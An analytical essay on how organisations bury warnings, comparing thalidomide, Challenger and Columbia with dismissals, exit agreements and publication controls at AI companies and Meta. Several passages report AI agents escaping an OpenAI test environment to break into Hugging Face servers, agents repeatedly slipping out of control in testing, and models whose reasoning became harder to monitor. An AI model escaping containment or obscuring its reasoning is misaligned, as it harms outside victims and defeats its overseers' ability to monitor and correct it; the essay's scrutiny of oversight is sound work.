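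Kelsey did not foresee missing limbs, and she later described her objections as largely theoretical. Her case had three of the seven conditions: the finding was uncertain, Merrell controlled the record, and a sales season was approaching. But she gained nothing from approval. Although she understood Murray's impatience, WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her as saying that "the responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs".

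Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* states that Kelsey had to prove the drug unsafe to reject it, while the FDA says that manufacturers had to provide evidence of safety. Her own account largely reconciles the two. Her silence would have favoured the company, so she had to name specific faults, but she could cite a lack of evidence as one. On the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, a lack of evidence counted against the people who wanted to wait.

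Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, could block sales of thalidomide but not Merrell's distribution of the drug for trials. The company had given it to about a thousand doctors whom it had not listed for the FDA, and some American women took it.

### Columbia, seventeen years after Challenger

NASA made many of the changes that the Rogers Commission recommended after Challenger. According to CAIB, the board that investigated Columbia, managers later undid them as successive governments pressed the agency to save money. NASA passed more work to contractors and cut its safety staff. A single person held at least three safety posts.

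As with the O-rings, engineers grew used to a problem the design did not allow for. Foam struck the shuttle so often that they came to see the damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster on another flight. Managers set a deadline for dealing with the problem, then moved it to after Columbia's mission. During that mission Linda Ham, who chaired the management team, reread the argument for continuing to fly after the October strike and called it "lousy" in an email to her superior. CAIB concluded that her main concern was the next flight, which a serious finding would have delayed. NASA had committed itself to launching a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and the schedule had no slack.

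The engineers' evidence was uncertain. They estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which tests had validated only for debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the program normally overestimated damage. A manager's summary of their work for Ham's team omitted their assumptions and doubts.

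Pictures of the wing could have reduced the uncertainty, but NASA dropped the three requests for them within 90 minutes of asking the military to prepare. Ham had asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, but she had not asked the team analysing the strike. That team then heard it had to show a "mandatory need", a phrase most members could not explain to investigators. Rodney Rocha, its co-chair, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

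Nobody in that chain had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could see. Ham also believed the crew could do nothing about any damage. At CAIB's request, NASA later worked out that it could have had the shuttle Atlantis ready by 10 February, five days before Columbia ran out of the canisters that cleaned its air. A rescue would have needed flawless preparation and exposed a second crew to the same risk from foam, but CAIB considered it feasible.

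CAIB explained the accident mainly through Vaughan's normalization of deviance, along with schedule pressure and a safety staff that depended on the programme it supervised. It also found that the reforms and 87 missions without a major accident had made people confident. That record was weak evidence of safety, because even at the engineers' old estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight, there was a 42% chance of flying that many missions without one. CAIB's report is not a fully independent test of Vaughan's theory, because it borrowed the theory, which was built on Challenger. CAIB also noted that the booster engineers had left a trail of increasingly worried memos before Challenger, whereas it found no such trail about foam.

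In these years NASA grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, for other faults such as damaged wiring and cracked metal balls in the fuel-line supports. It did so under the same hierarchy and budget pressures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board points out that those faults had a clear connection to losing a shuttle, while the evidence of danger from foam and eroded O-rings was mixed.

### The warnings nobody remembers

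Somebody gave a warning before most of the disasters that investigators study. The same organizations also set aside many warnings that came to nothing, but no commission publishes those memos. If a deadline was approaching before nine in ten disasters and also before nine in ten uneventful launches, then deadlines don't explain the disasters. Kelsey's case is also known because of its outcome, since she would have held thalidomide back on the same grounds if it had been harmless, but few people would have heard of her.

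Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. Roese and Vohs (2012) report that hindsight routinely affects how people judge a defendant's past conduct, although many countries' laws allow them to consider only what the defendant could have known. In *Hindsight bias*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a city had been negligent. Of those who knew the outcome and were told to avoid hindsight, 56% found the city negligent, and the instructions made no difference.

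Yudkowsky argues that to prevent the Challenger disaster, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious beforehand as the O-ring problem did, which would have cost far more than repairing one joint. In a reply to a reader, he adds that Feynman mostly avoided the mistake by arguing for a general policy.

The burden of such a policy depends on the response each warning requires. In the statisticians' estimates, waiting for warmer weather would have cut Challenger's risk by 11 percentage points. If only one in ten equally alarming warnings was sound, the average benefit of waiting would fall to 1.1 points. Delay would still be worthwhile if it did less than about a ninetieth of the harm of losing a shuttle and its crew, which was probably true of a short postponement. Redesigning ten parts to fix one is harder to justify. On Columbia, acting on the warning would at first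 have required only turning the shuttle for a photograph and interrupting some experiments, so the objection is weak there.

To answer the objection fully, researchers would have to start from warnings instead of disasters. They would collect every warning that staff raised over some period and, before learning what happened, record which conditions applied to each. Then they could compare how organizations treated sound and unsound warnings under each condition. Nobody seems to have done this. Few organizations keep a list of warnings, and the suppressed ones would be the most likely to be missing.

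Since 1992 the FDA has worked to review deadlines, and Congress has tied the agency's authority to collect fees from drug companies to meeting them. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* describes a study, led by political scientist Daniel Carpenter, of 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 drugs approved within two months of the deadline, 14% (about 14 drugs) later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% (6 or 7 drugs) of the other 216. Chance would produce a gap at least this large less than one time in a hundred.

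The study provoked debate with FDA officials. The link between approvals just before the deadline and later safety problems may arise because difficult applications take longest and carry the most risk anyway. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covered a longer period, matched comparable drugs in supplementary analyses, and again found the link. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that officials rush the final stage, when they settle the label and the plans for managing risk. This is evidence of worse decisions under a deadline, but it doesn't show that anyone buried a warning.

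The FDA also keeps unusually good records of advice it rejects. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that between 2010 and 2021 the agency went against 25 of its outside advisers' 207 votes on initial approvals, or 12%. In 20 of those cases it approved a drug that the advisers had voted against. However, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the wider literature, reports that the agency is usually more cautious than its advisers when they differ. Tracking the 20 drugs would reveal little, because the sample is so small. If about 6% of new drugs develop severe problems, as in Carpenter's sample, one or two of the 20 would be expected to do so anyway, and even twice that number could still be due to chance.

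*Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* examines objections from agency staff about drugs approved between 2011 and 2015. It excludes drugs that the FDA rejected, so it also omits the objections that succeeded.

### Which conditions hold up

| Condition | Lysenko | Challenger | Drug trials | Soviet physics | Thalidomide | Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider gains, others bear the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | Yes |
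| Finding open to doubt | At first | Yes | Mainly harms | | Yes | Yes |
| Payer controls the record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One route upward | Yes | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| Dissent costly | Yes | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | | Somewhat |
| Outsiders cannot check | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | | Yes |
| Promise or deadline | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the first condition separates the four failures from the two cases that turned out better. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each entry were a coin toss, at least one of the seven conditions would match the outcomes perfectly about 10% of the time. Anyone filling in the table also already knows how each case ended. Kelsey had both the power to refuse and no stake in approval, so her case cannot show which mattered more. Still, the first condition has the best support of the seven, because the same pattern follows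 from the arithmetic of delay given earlier.

Uncertainty can bury a warning when the people raising it have to prove danger, as the engineers at NASA did. At the FDA, a gap in Merrell's evidence was enough to stop the drug. The strength of the evidence also seems to have mattered at NASA, which was ready to ground the shuttle for clearer faults. A deadline did not make Kelsey approve the drug, but later FDA approvals suggest that deadlines make mistakes more likely.

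The contrasts cannot show whether controlling the record helps to bury warnings, because the funder controlled it in all six cases. Turner's comparison of journal articles with the FDA's files is better evidence, since it showed what companies did with that control.

The other three conditions remain conjecture. Soviet physicists faced all of them and kept their field, while Kelsey faced none, so the two cases with better outcomes give conflicting evidence about whether these conditions matter.

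## Dismissals, resignations and exit agreements at AI companies

AI companies operate under most of the conditions in which other organizations buried warnings. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, earn money by releasing those models, run most of the safety tests themselves and often work towards an announced date. Since 2020, several people who raised unwelcome concerns at Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude) have lost their jobs or resigned. No accident commission has examined these cases, so most of the evidence consists of statements by the companies and the people who left. OpenAI's exit agreements are better documented because the contracts leaked.

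### Google and Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied AI ethics. In autumn 2020 she and colleagues inside and outside the company wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They argued that training such models uses a great deal of energy, that the models absorb prejudice from text on the internet, and that readers mistake fluent output for understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

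In November managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. By her account, they would not say who had reviewed it, and a manager read the objections to her from a confidential document. She replied that she would remove her name if Google explained the review process, and otherwise would agree a date to leave. She also emailed an internal list, urging colleagues to stop working on diversity programmes that changed nothing. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation immediately, and said parts of that email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

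Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review one day before the deadline, when the rules required two weeks. He added that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. A reviewer could fairly object to the paper's quality because of missing research, though reviewers usually ask for revisions in such cases. The complaint about lateness is weaker. Google employees who supported Gebru analyzed review records and found that nearly half of all papers had been submitted with a day's notice or less. If that is accurate, Google enforced a rule against her that it let others break, which is the double standard that Martin considers the most reliable sign of unfair treatment.

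Google's chief executive promised to review the episode, but the company did not publish the findings. In February 2021 it also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead and co-author, saying that she had moved confidential documents out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The paper appeared the next month and became one of the most cited in its field, so its argument reached the public whatever Google intended. The record therefore supports a charge of unfair procedure better than one of successful suppression. Gebru's ultimatum and her email also gave Google reasons to part with her that were unrelated to the paper.

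### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Signatories could not reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported the agreement's terms that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI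 power over vested equity, some of which Altman had signed in 2023. His signature shows that the provision had passed through the company's top management, but it doesn't prove that he knew about it, because executives sign many papers they have not studied.

The documents also let OpenAI exclude former employees from the occasional sales where staff could turn their equity into cash, so it could make a stake almost worthless without cancelling it. Within days of Piper's report, OpenAI released most former employees from their promises and dropped the clause. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

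Altman's point that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is a weak defence, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that people obey. The agreements meet the definition of suppression more clearly than any of the dismissals do, since they silenced criticism whether or not it was well founded. The number of warnings they stopped is unknown, and the secrecy clause makes it hard to find out.

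In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. In the letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, the signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to create an anonymous route for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. That demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would decide when the other routes have failed.

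Platformer complained that the signatories offered few details of the recklessness they alleged. Confidentiality explains part of the vagueness, but readers still could not check whether any particular hazard existed. Kokotajlo did give the *New York Times* one example that others could check. He said that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had tested a version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

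That July the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI answered that its policies protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit terms. A complaint is only an allegation, and the SEC usually keeps its inquiries confidential. In a letter, Senator Schatz's office pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation, and asked whether the company followed such rules itself. OpenAI published a written policy on raising concerns later that year.

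### Resigning as a warning

An employee can also warn the public by leaving. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power in 2023 and that it dissolved the team when its leaders left.

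Altman did not dispute the criticism. In a post reproduced with Altman and Brockman's *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* (2024), he agreed that "we have a lot more to do". OpenAI has not released the records that would make it easy to check Leike's complaint about computing power. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, and OpenAI lost one of the people best placed to notice later problems.

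Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months at the company, drew far more attention in Congress. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack contributed to Coxon's decision, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 8 September he wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two current Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that developers believed AI could cause human extinction.

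*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of hurrying. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

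Coxon also agreed to testify to New York's city council, which was considering a plan to pay whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies incur. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives only after the council's speaker warned of subpoenas.

Coxon gave up his equity, according to Solender. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though someone who leaves after four months has usually earned little of a grant that vests over years. It is not evidence that his forecast is right. His main claim was about what his colleagues believed, and two of them immediately confirmed it. Anthropic had not hidden that belief either, since it warned of "existential risks to humanity" in its filing for a stock-market listing. Coxon mostly got politicians to notice a view that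 the industry had already stated in public, rather than exposing a suppressed finding.

### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024. He had written a memo arguing that the company protected its models poorly against foreign spies, and sent it to the board after a serious security incident. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, relays his account that HR called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and gave him a formal warning. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him it was firing him for sharing a document with three outside researchers for comment. He says he had removed anything sensitive from it, and that the company told him it would only have warned him if not for the memo. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his departure.

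In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow sexual content, and had raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and not because of the issues she had raised. She flatly denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger whistleblower law, treat the case as part of a pattern, but say that almost no one could prove retaliation. It would help to know whether the male employee complained before or after she objected to the product, but the timing wouldn't settle the question, because a later complaint could still be true and the company could have left an earlier one unused until she became inconvenient.

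### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood studies how to keep AI systems under control. They published their report in late August 2026 and called their investigation "brief". On 9 September, a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI had limited the audit and that the agents' operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. Three days later, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

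Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang co-led a programme that drew up safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In its first statement, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). They gave their own accounts on 8 October in posts on X and an open letter.

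| | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies of the time |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared company secrets, and he removed sensitive details from documents |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistaken click within minutes |

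Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to keep its promise to outside auditors, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also denied being the source of an article in *The Information* on 1 September about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. A rumour inside the company connected them with a leaked board-level memo, but they said nobody had ever raised this with them.

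OpenAI replied the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluator. That wording suggests their work with the evaluator, METR, was part of the case against them, although OpenAI did not link that work to the firings when it spoke to *Fortune*. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

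OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues say that the investigation was unprecedented, that the company was writing its policies as it went along, and that Balesni checked his outside work with his managers. OpenAI could largely settle whether a clear rule existed by publishing the rules in force that summer and the dates it changed them.

More details emerged later in October. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Many people use that setting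 for ordinary privacy, though it can also hide a leak, and the deleted messages can't settle whether the accusation is true. The three maintain that they never shared confidential information outside the company.

Their work made the boundary unusually hard to draw. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is one of the main ways to catch a model planning something harmful. All three had worked to keep that reasoning readable, and Korbak had investigated why it had become less readable in OpenAI's newest family of models. Outside experts could better judge the danger of this change if they knew how the models are built, but developers have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their designs secret.

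On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. If that report is right, the episode resembles Challenger more closely than the dismissals do, because decision-makers heard a specific warning and put the schedule first. That alone would be overruling, but the lawmakers add that OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its August reply to Casar's earlier letter, which would be a failure of disclosure if his questions covered them.

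The warning also seems to have been sound. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that its new monitoring system, run on a replay of the events, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A monitor will do better on a replay if engineers built it after learning what to look for, but 30 hours is a wide margin. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court has yet to rule on these claims.

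Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is nearly right. The victim of the Hugging Face attack was outside OpenAI and could report it, but when an incident stays inside a company's own systems, there is no outside victim to report it.

### Why motive is hard to prove

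Most American employment is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone at any time for any lawful reason, usually without saying why. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, which leaves him little to rebut. Employers also keep personnel files confidential, partly to protect the employee and partly because publishing an accusation can lead to a libel suit. A company's statement about a dismissal would therefore be much the same whether or not it had good grounds.

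A dismissal soon after someone raises a safety concern is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks. Suppose 200 people at a company raise a safety concern in a year, and the company dismisses 3% of its staff annually for unrelated reasons. Six of the 200 would lose their jobs even without retaliation. If those dismissals were spread evenly over the following year, one would come within two months of the concern (200 × 0.03 × 2/12 = 1). The safety executive's case could be such a coincidence. The dismissal of three safety staff in one week is much harder to attribute to chance, but the three dismissals were not independent, because OpenAI describes a single investigation that covered all of them.

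AI companies also have real secrets to protect. Free Press Journal notes that the October dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. After such an arrest, a company might punish careless handling of information more severely than before. That would be unfair to people who had followed the old norms, but it would not be retaliation for a safety finding.

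A company can have several motives for dismissing someone. By Aschenbrenner's account, sharing the document gave OpenAI a reason to discipline him, and the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. A useful test is whether the company would have dismissed someone who did the same thing but had never raised a concern. The review records partly answer that question in Gebru's case. Answering it for the October dismissals would require figures that only OpenAI has, such as how many other employees used disappearing messages with outside researchers or opened an email by mistake, and what happened to them. The House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups, but they would learn more from a list of people who did the same things as the dismissed employees and kept their jobs.

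Martin also looks at whether the accuser is willing to discuss the issue. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with specific concerns, but the company has answered only in general terms. None of the three responded to NPR's interview requests, though they have published far more detail than OpenAI has.

If the researchers' accounts are accurate, OpenAI did poorly on the four procedural questions in the October case. Nobody outside the company weighed the charges, the three researchers received no written reasons they could answer, and all of them lost their jobs. It is harder to name a finding that the dismissals suppressed. METR and Redwood had published their report a month before, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said publicly that the ability to read models' reasoning was fragile and getting worse. The three feared that OpenAI would use their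 dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November it signed an agreement giving METR and three other evaluators a continuing role inside the company. More plausibly, the dismissals could hinder future findings if the remaining staff decide that talking to an outside evaluator is too risky.

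## Who decides which AI safety research is published

Most safety researchers at AI companies keep their jobs and publish regularly, but the company decides which of their results become public and in what form. To disclose an unwelcome finding, a researcher therefore needs permission from people whom the disclosure may hurt.

### From result to publication

A researcher usually writes up a result for colleagues first. The research manager can stop it there by calling the work weak or assigning the researcher other work. Reviewers outside the team then check whether a paper would reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. Lawyers look for breaches of privacy and for admissions that an opponent could use in court, and communications staff consider how journalists will read it. Executives can step in at any point. The details vary between companies, and outsiders know them mainly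 from staff, leaks and lawsuits.

The stated reason for holding back a paper can hide the real one. A paper on how to get past a model's safeguards is both an embarrassment to the company and a security risk until the company fixes the flaw. A manager worried about the embarrassment can truthfully cite security, and the researcher may never know which reason mattered.

A blog post goes through similar checks but needs no outside referee. A system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and known faults, is also due by the launch date. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, calling the release a "preview". Fortune (2025) reports that Google had promised at an international summit to report its models' capabilities and risks publicly, and that it published a six-page card three weeks after the release. Until then, people used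 the model without the company's account of its risks, though the delay doesn't show that Google was hiding a bad result.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that authors now needed several approvals and that some papers had to wait six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers blocked other papers altogether. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company held back work in which Google's models performed worse or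 that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

According to the blogger Berkowitz's summary, DeepMind replied that the new process avoids wasted effort by telling researchers early on what they can publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

All these reports repeat one newspaper article with mostly unnamed sources, so they don't corroborate each other. Much of what they describe is also ordinary commercial secrecy. A company that keeps a new training method from its competitors isn't suppressing a safety finding, and a paper in which Gemini loses to a rival may test a skill unrelated to safety, such as arithmetic. The work on OpenAI's weaknesses is closer to a safety finding, if those weaknesses were security flaws. The article is good evidence that DeepMind's reviewers could block a safety finding because it looked bad, but it doesn't identify a case where they did.

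Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. In a farewell message, he wrote that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. *Wired*, which broke the story, found that at least one other member of the team had left. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the company has allegedly grown more cautious about negative findings, such as figures on the jobs AI might replace.

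OpenAI rejected this account. A spokesman told *Wired* that the team did rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, had written to staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. OpenAI also brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own studies, though they don't necessarily have the right to publish them.

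Cunningham now works at METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, he co-wrote research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, which the company published. Nobody has publicly identified a finished study that OpenAI blocked. His resignation suggests that at least one well-placed economist thought the company was screening research for its message, but outsiders can't tell how much research it withheld or whether any of that research concerned serious harm.

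### Meta's research on young users

Far more is known about Meta, because courts have forced it to hand over internal documents. The disputed research concerns social media and virtual reality rather than AI models, but it goes through the same kind of review, in which company lawyers and managers check the work before researchers can make it public.

In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran a study, called Project Mercury, of what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta ended the study and did not publish the result, which became public in November 2025 through a lawsuit by US school districts. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project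 (2025) quotes an unnamed employee who asked whether a leak would make Meta look like tobacco companies that had kept quiet about cigarettes.

ThePrint's *US filings allege Meta shut down internal research after it found 'evidence'* (2025) reports that Meta says it stopped Mercury, its internal study of people who gave up Facebook, because the method was flawed. Participants in such a study know they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman quoted by Legal Reader, said that Mercury was a pilot to see whether the researchers could overcome this problem, and that they could not. Tech Oversight Project says Meta gave harmful media coverage as its reason for stopping. That could mean managers feared bad publicity, or thought it had influenced the participants' answers.

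The objection to the method is reasonable, but it is a weak reason to keep the result private. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues faced the same difficulty in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), which found that four weeks without Facebook slightly improved people's well-being. They published their result and let readers judge it, as Meta could have done.

Cayce Savage, who led research on young users of Meta's virtual-reality headsets, told the Senate that lawyers rejected topics as too "sensitive" or "risky", including what harm children were suffering (Savage, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*). She said they also edited survey questions, removed information from reports and controlled who could read them. She collected evidence from public reviews of the apps because she was barred from studying the children directly.

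Meta told the *Washington Post* that its lawyers only advise, that research leaders choose the studies, and that lawyers never edit results. This may be less of a contradiction than it seems, because Savage says research managers repeatedly told staff to defer to the lawyers. If they did, the lawyers' advice would have had much the same effect as an order.

In the most serious allegation, Sattizahn told senators that his team had learned of children in Germany facing demands for sex acts and nude photographs in virtual reality, and that Meta ordered him to erase the evidence. Meta replied that any such deletion would have been to comply with privacy laws on data about children under 13. According to Savage, the information came from an interview with a child's mother, who had consented. Privacy law might justify deleting a recording that identified a child, but it is hard to see why it would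 require removing a general finding from a report.

A judge has partly supported the researchers. The District of Columbia's attorney general, who was suing Meta over teenagers' mental health, asked for documents that the company said were covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to produce them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, she found that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their research to reduce the company's liability. Privilege does not protect advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud, and she found probable cause, a lower standard than proof at trial, that this exception applied. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that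 Meta disagreed and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

In July 2026 the District's Court of Appeals refused to overturn the order. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had supported Meta, reports that the court found no "clear and indisputable error", a test that a wrong ruling can still pass. Eslinger (2025) reports in *Meta Can't Block 'Disgruntled' Researcher's Depo Responses* that a judge in a separate federal case stopped Meta from using privilege to limit what a former researcher could say under questioning.

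Two juries ruled against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, 2026). In New Mexico, jurors imposed $375 million in penalties and found that the company had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. In August, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention, and Meta said it would appeal (ABC News, *Court orders Meta to pay $567M to address kids' mental health online*, 2026). In Los Angeles, jurors found by ten votes to two that Meta and YouTube knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

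At the end of August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with more than fifty state and territorial attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement ended a trial in Oakland after barely a week, before the jury could decide whether Meta had misled the public. The school districts' lawsuits continue. The companies settled the first in May, and Tech Oversight Project (2026) expects the next federal school-district trial in January 2027. No court seems to have decided why Meta ended Project Mercury.

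The settlement also takes some control over research away from Meta. An independent auditor will be able to read internal documents and raw data and take concerns to the attorneys general. However, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes a researcher who expects the states to have to keep the audit reports confidential. Platformer describes a new independent foundation that will study how social media affects well-being, using data from people who agree to share it. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta also may not make misleading statements about its safety features.

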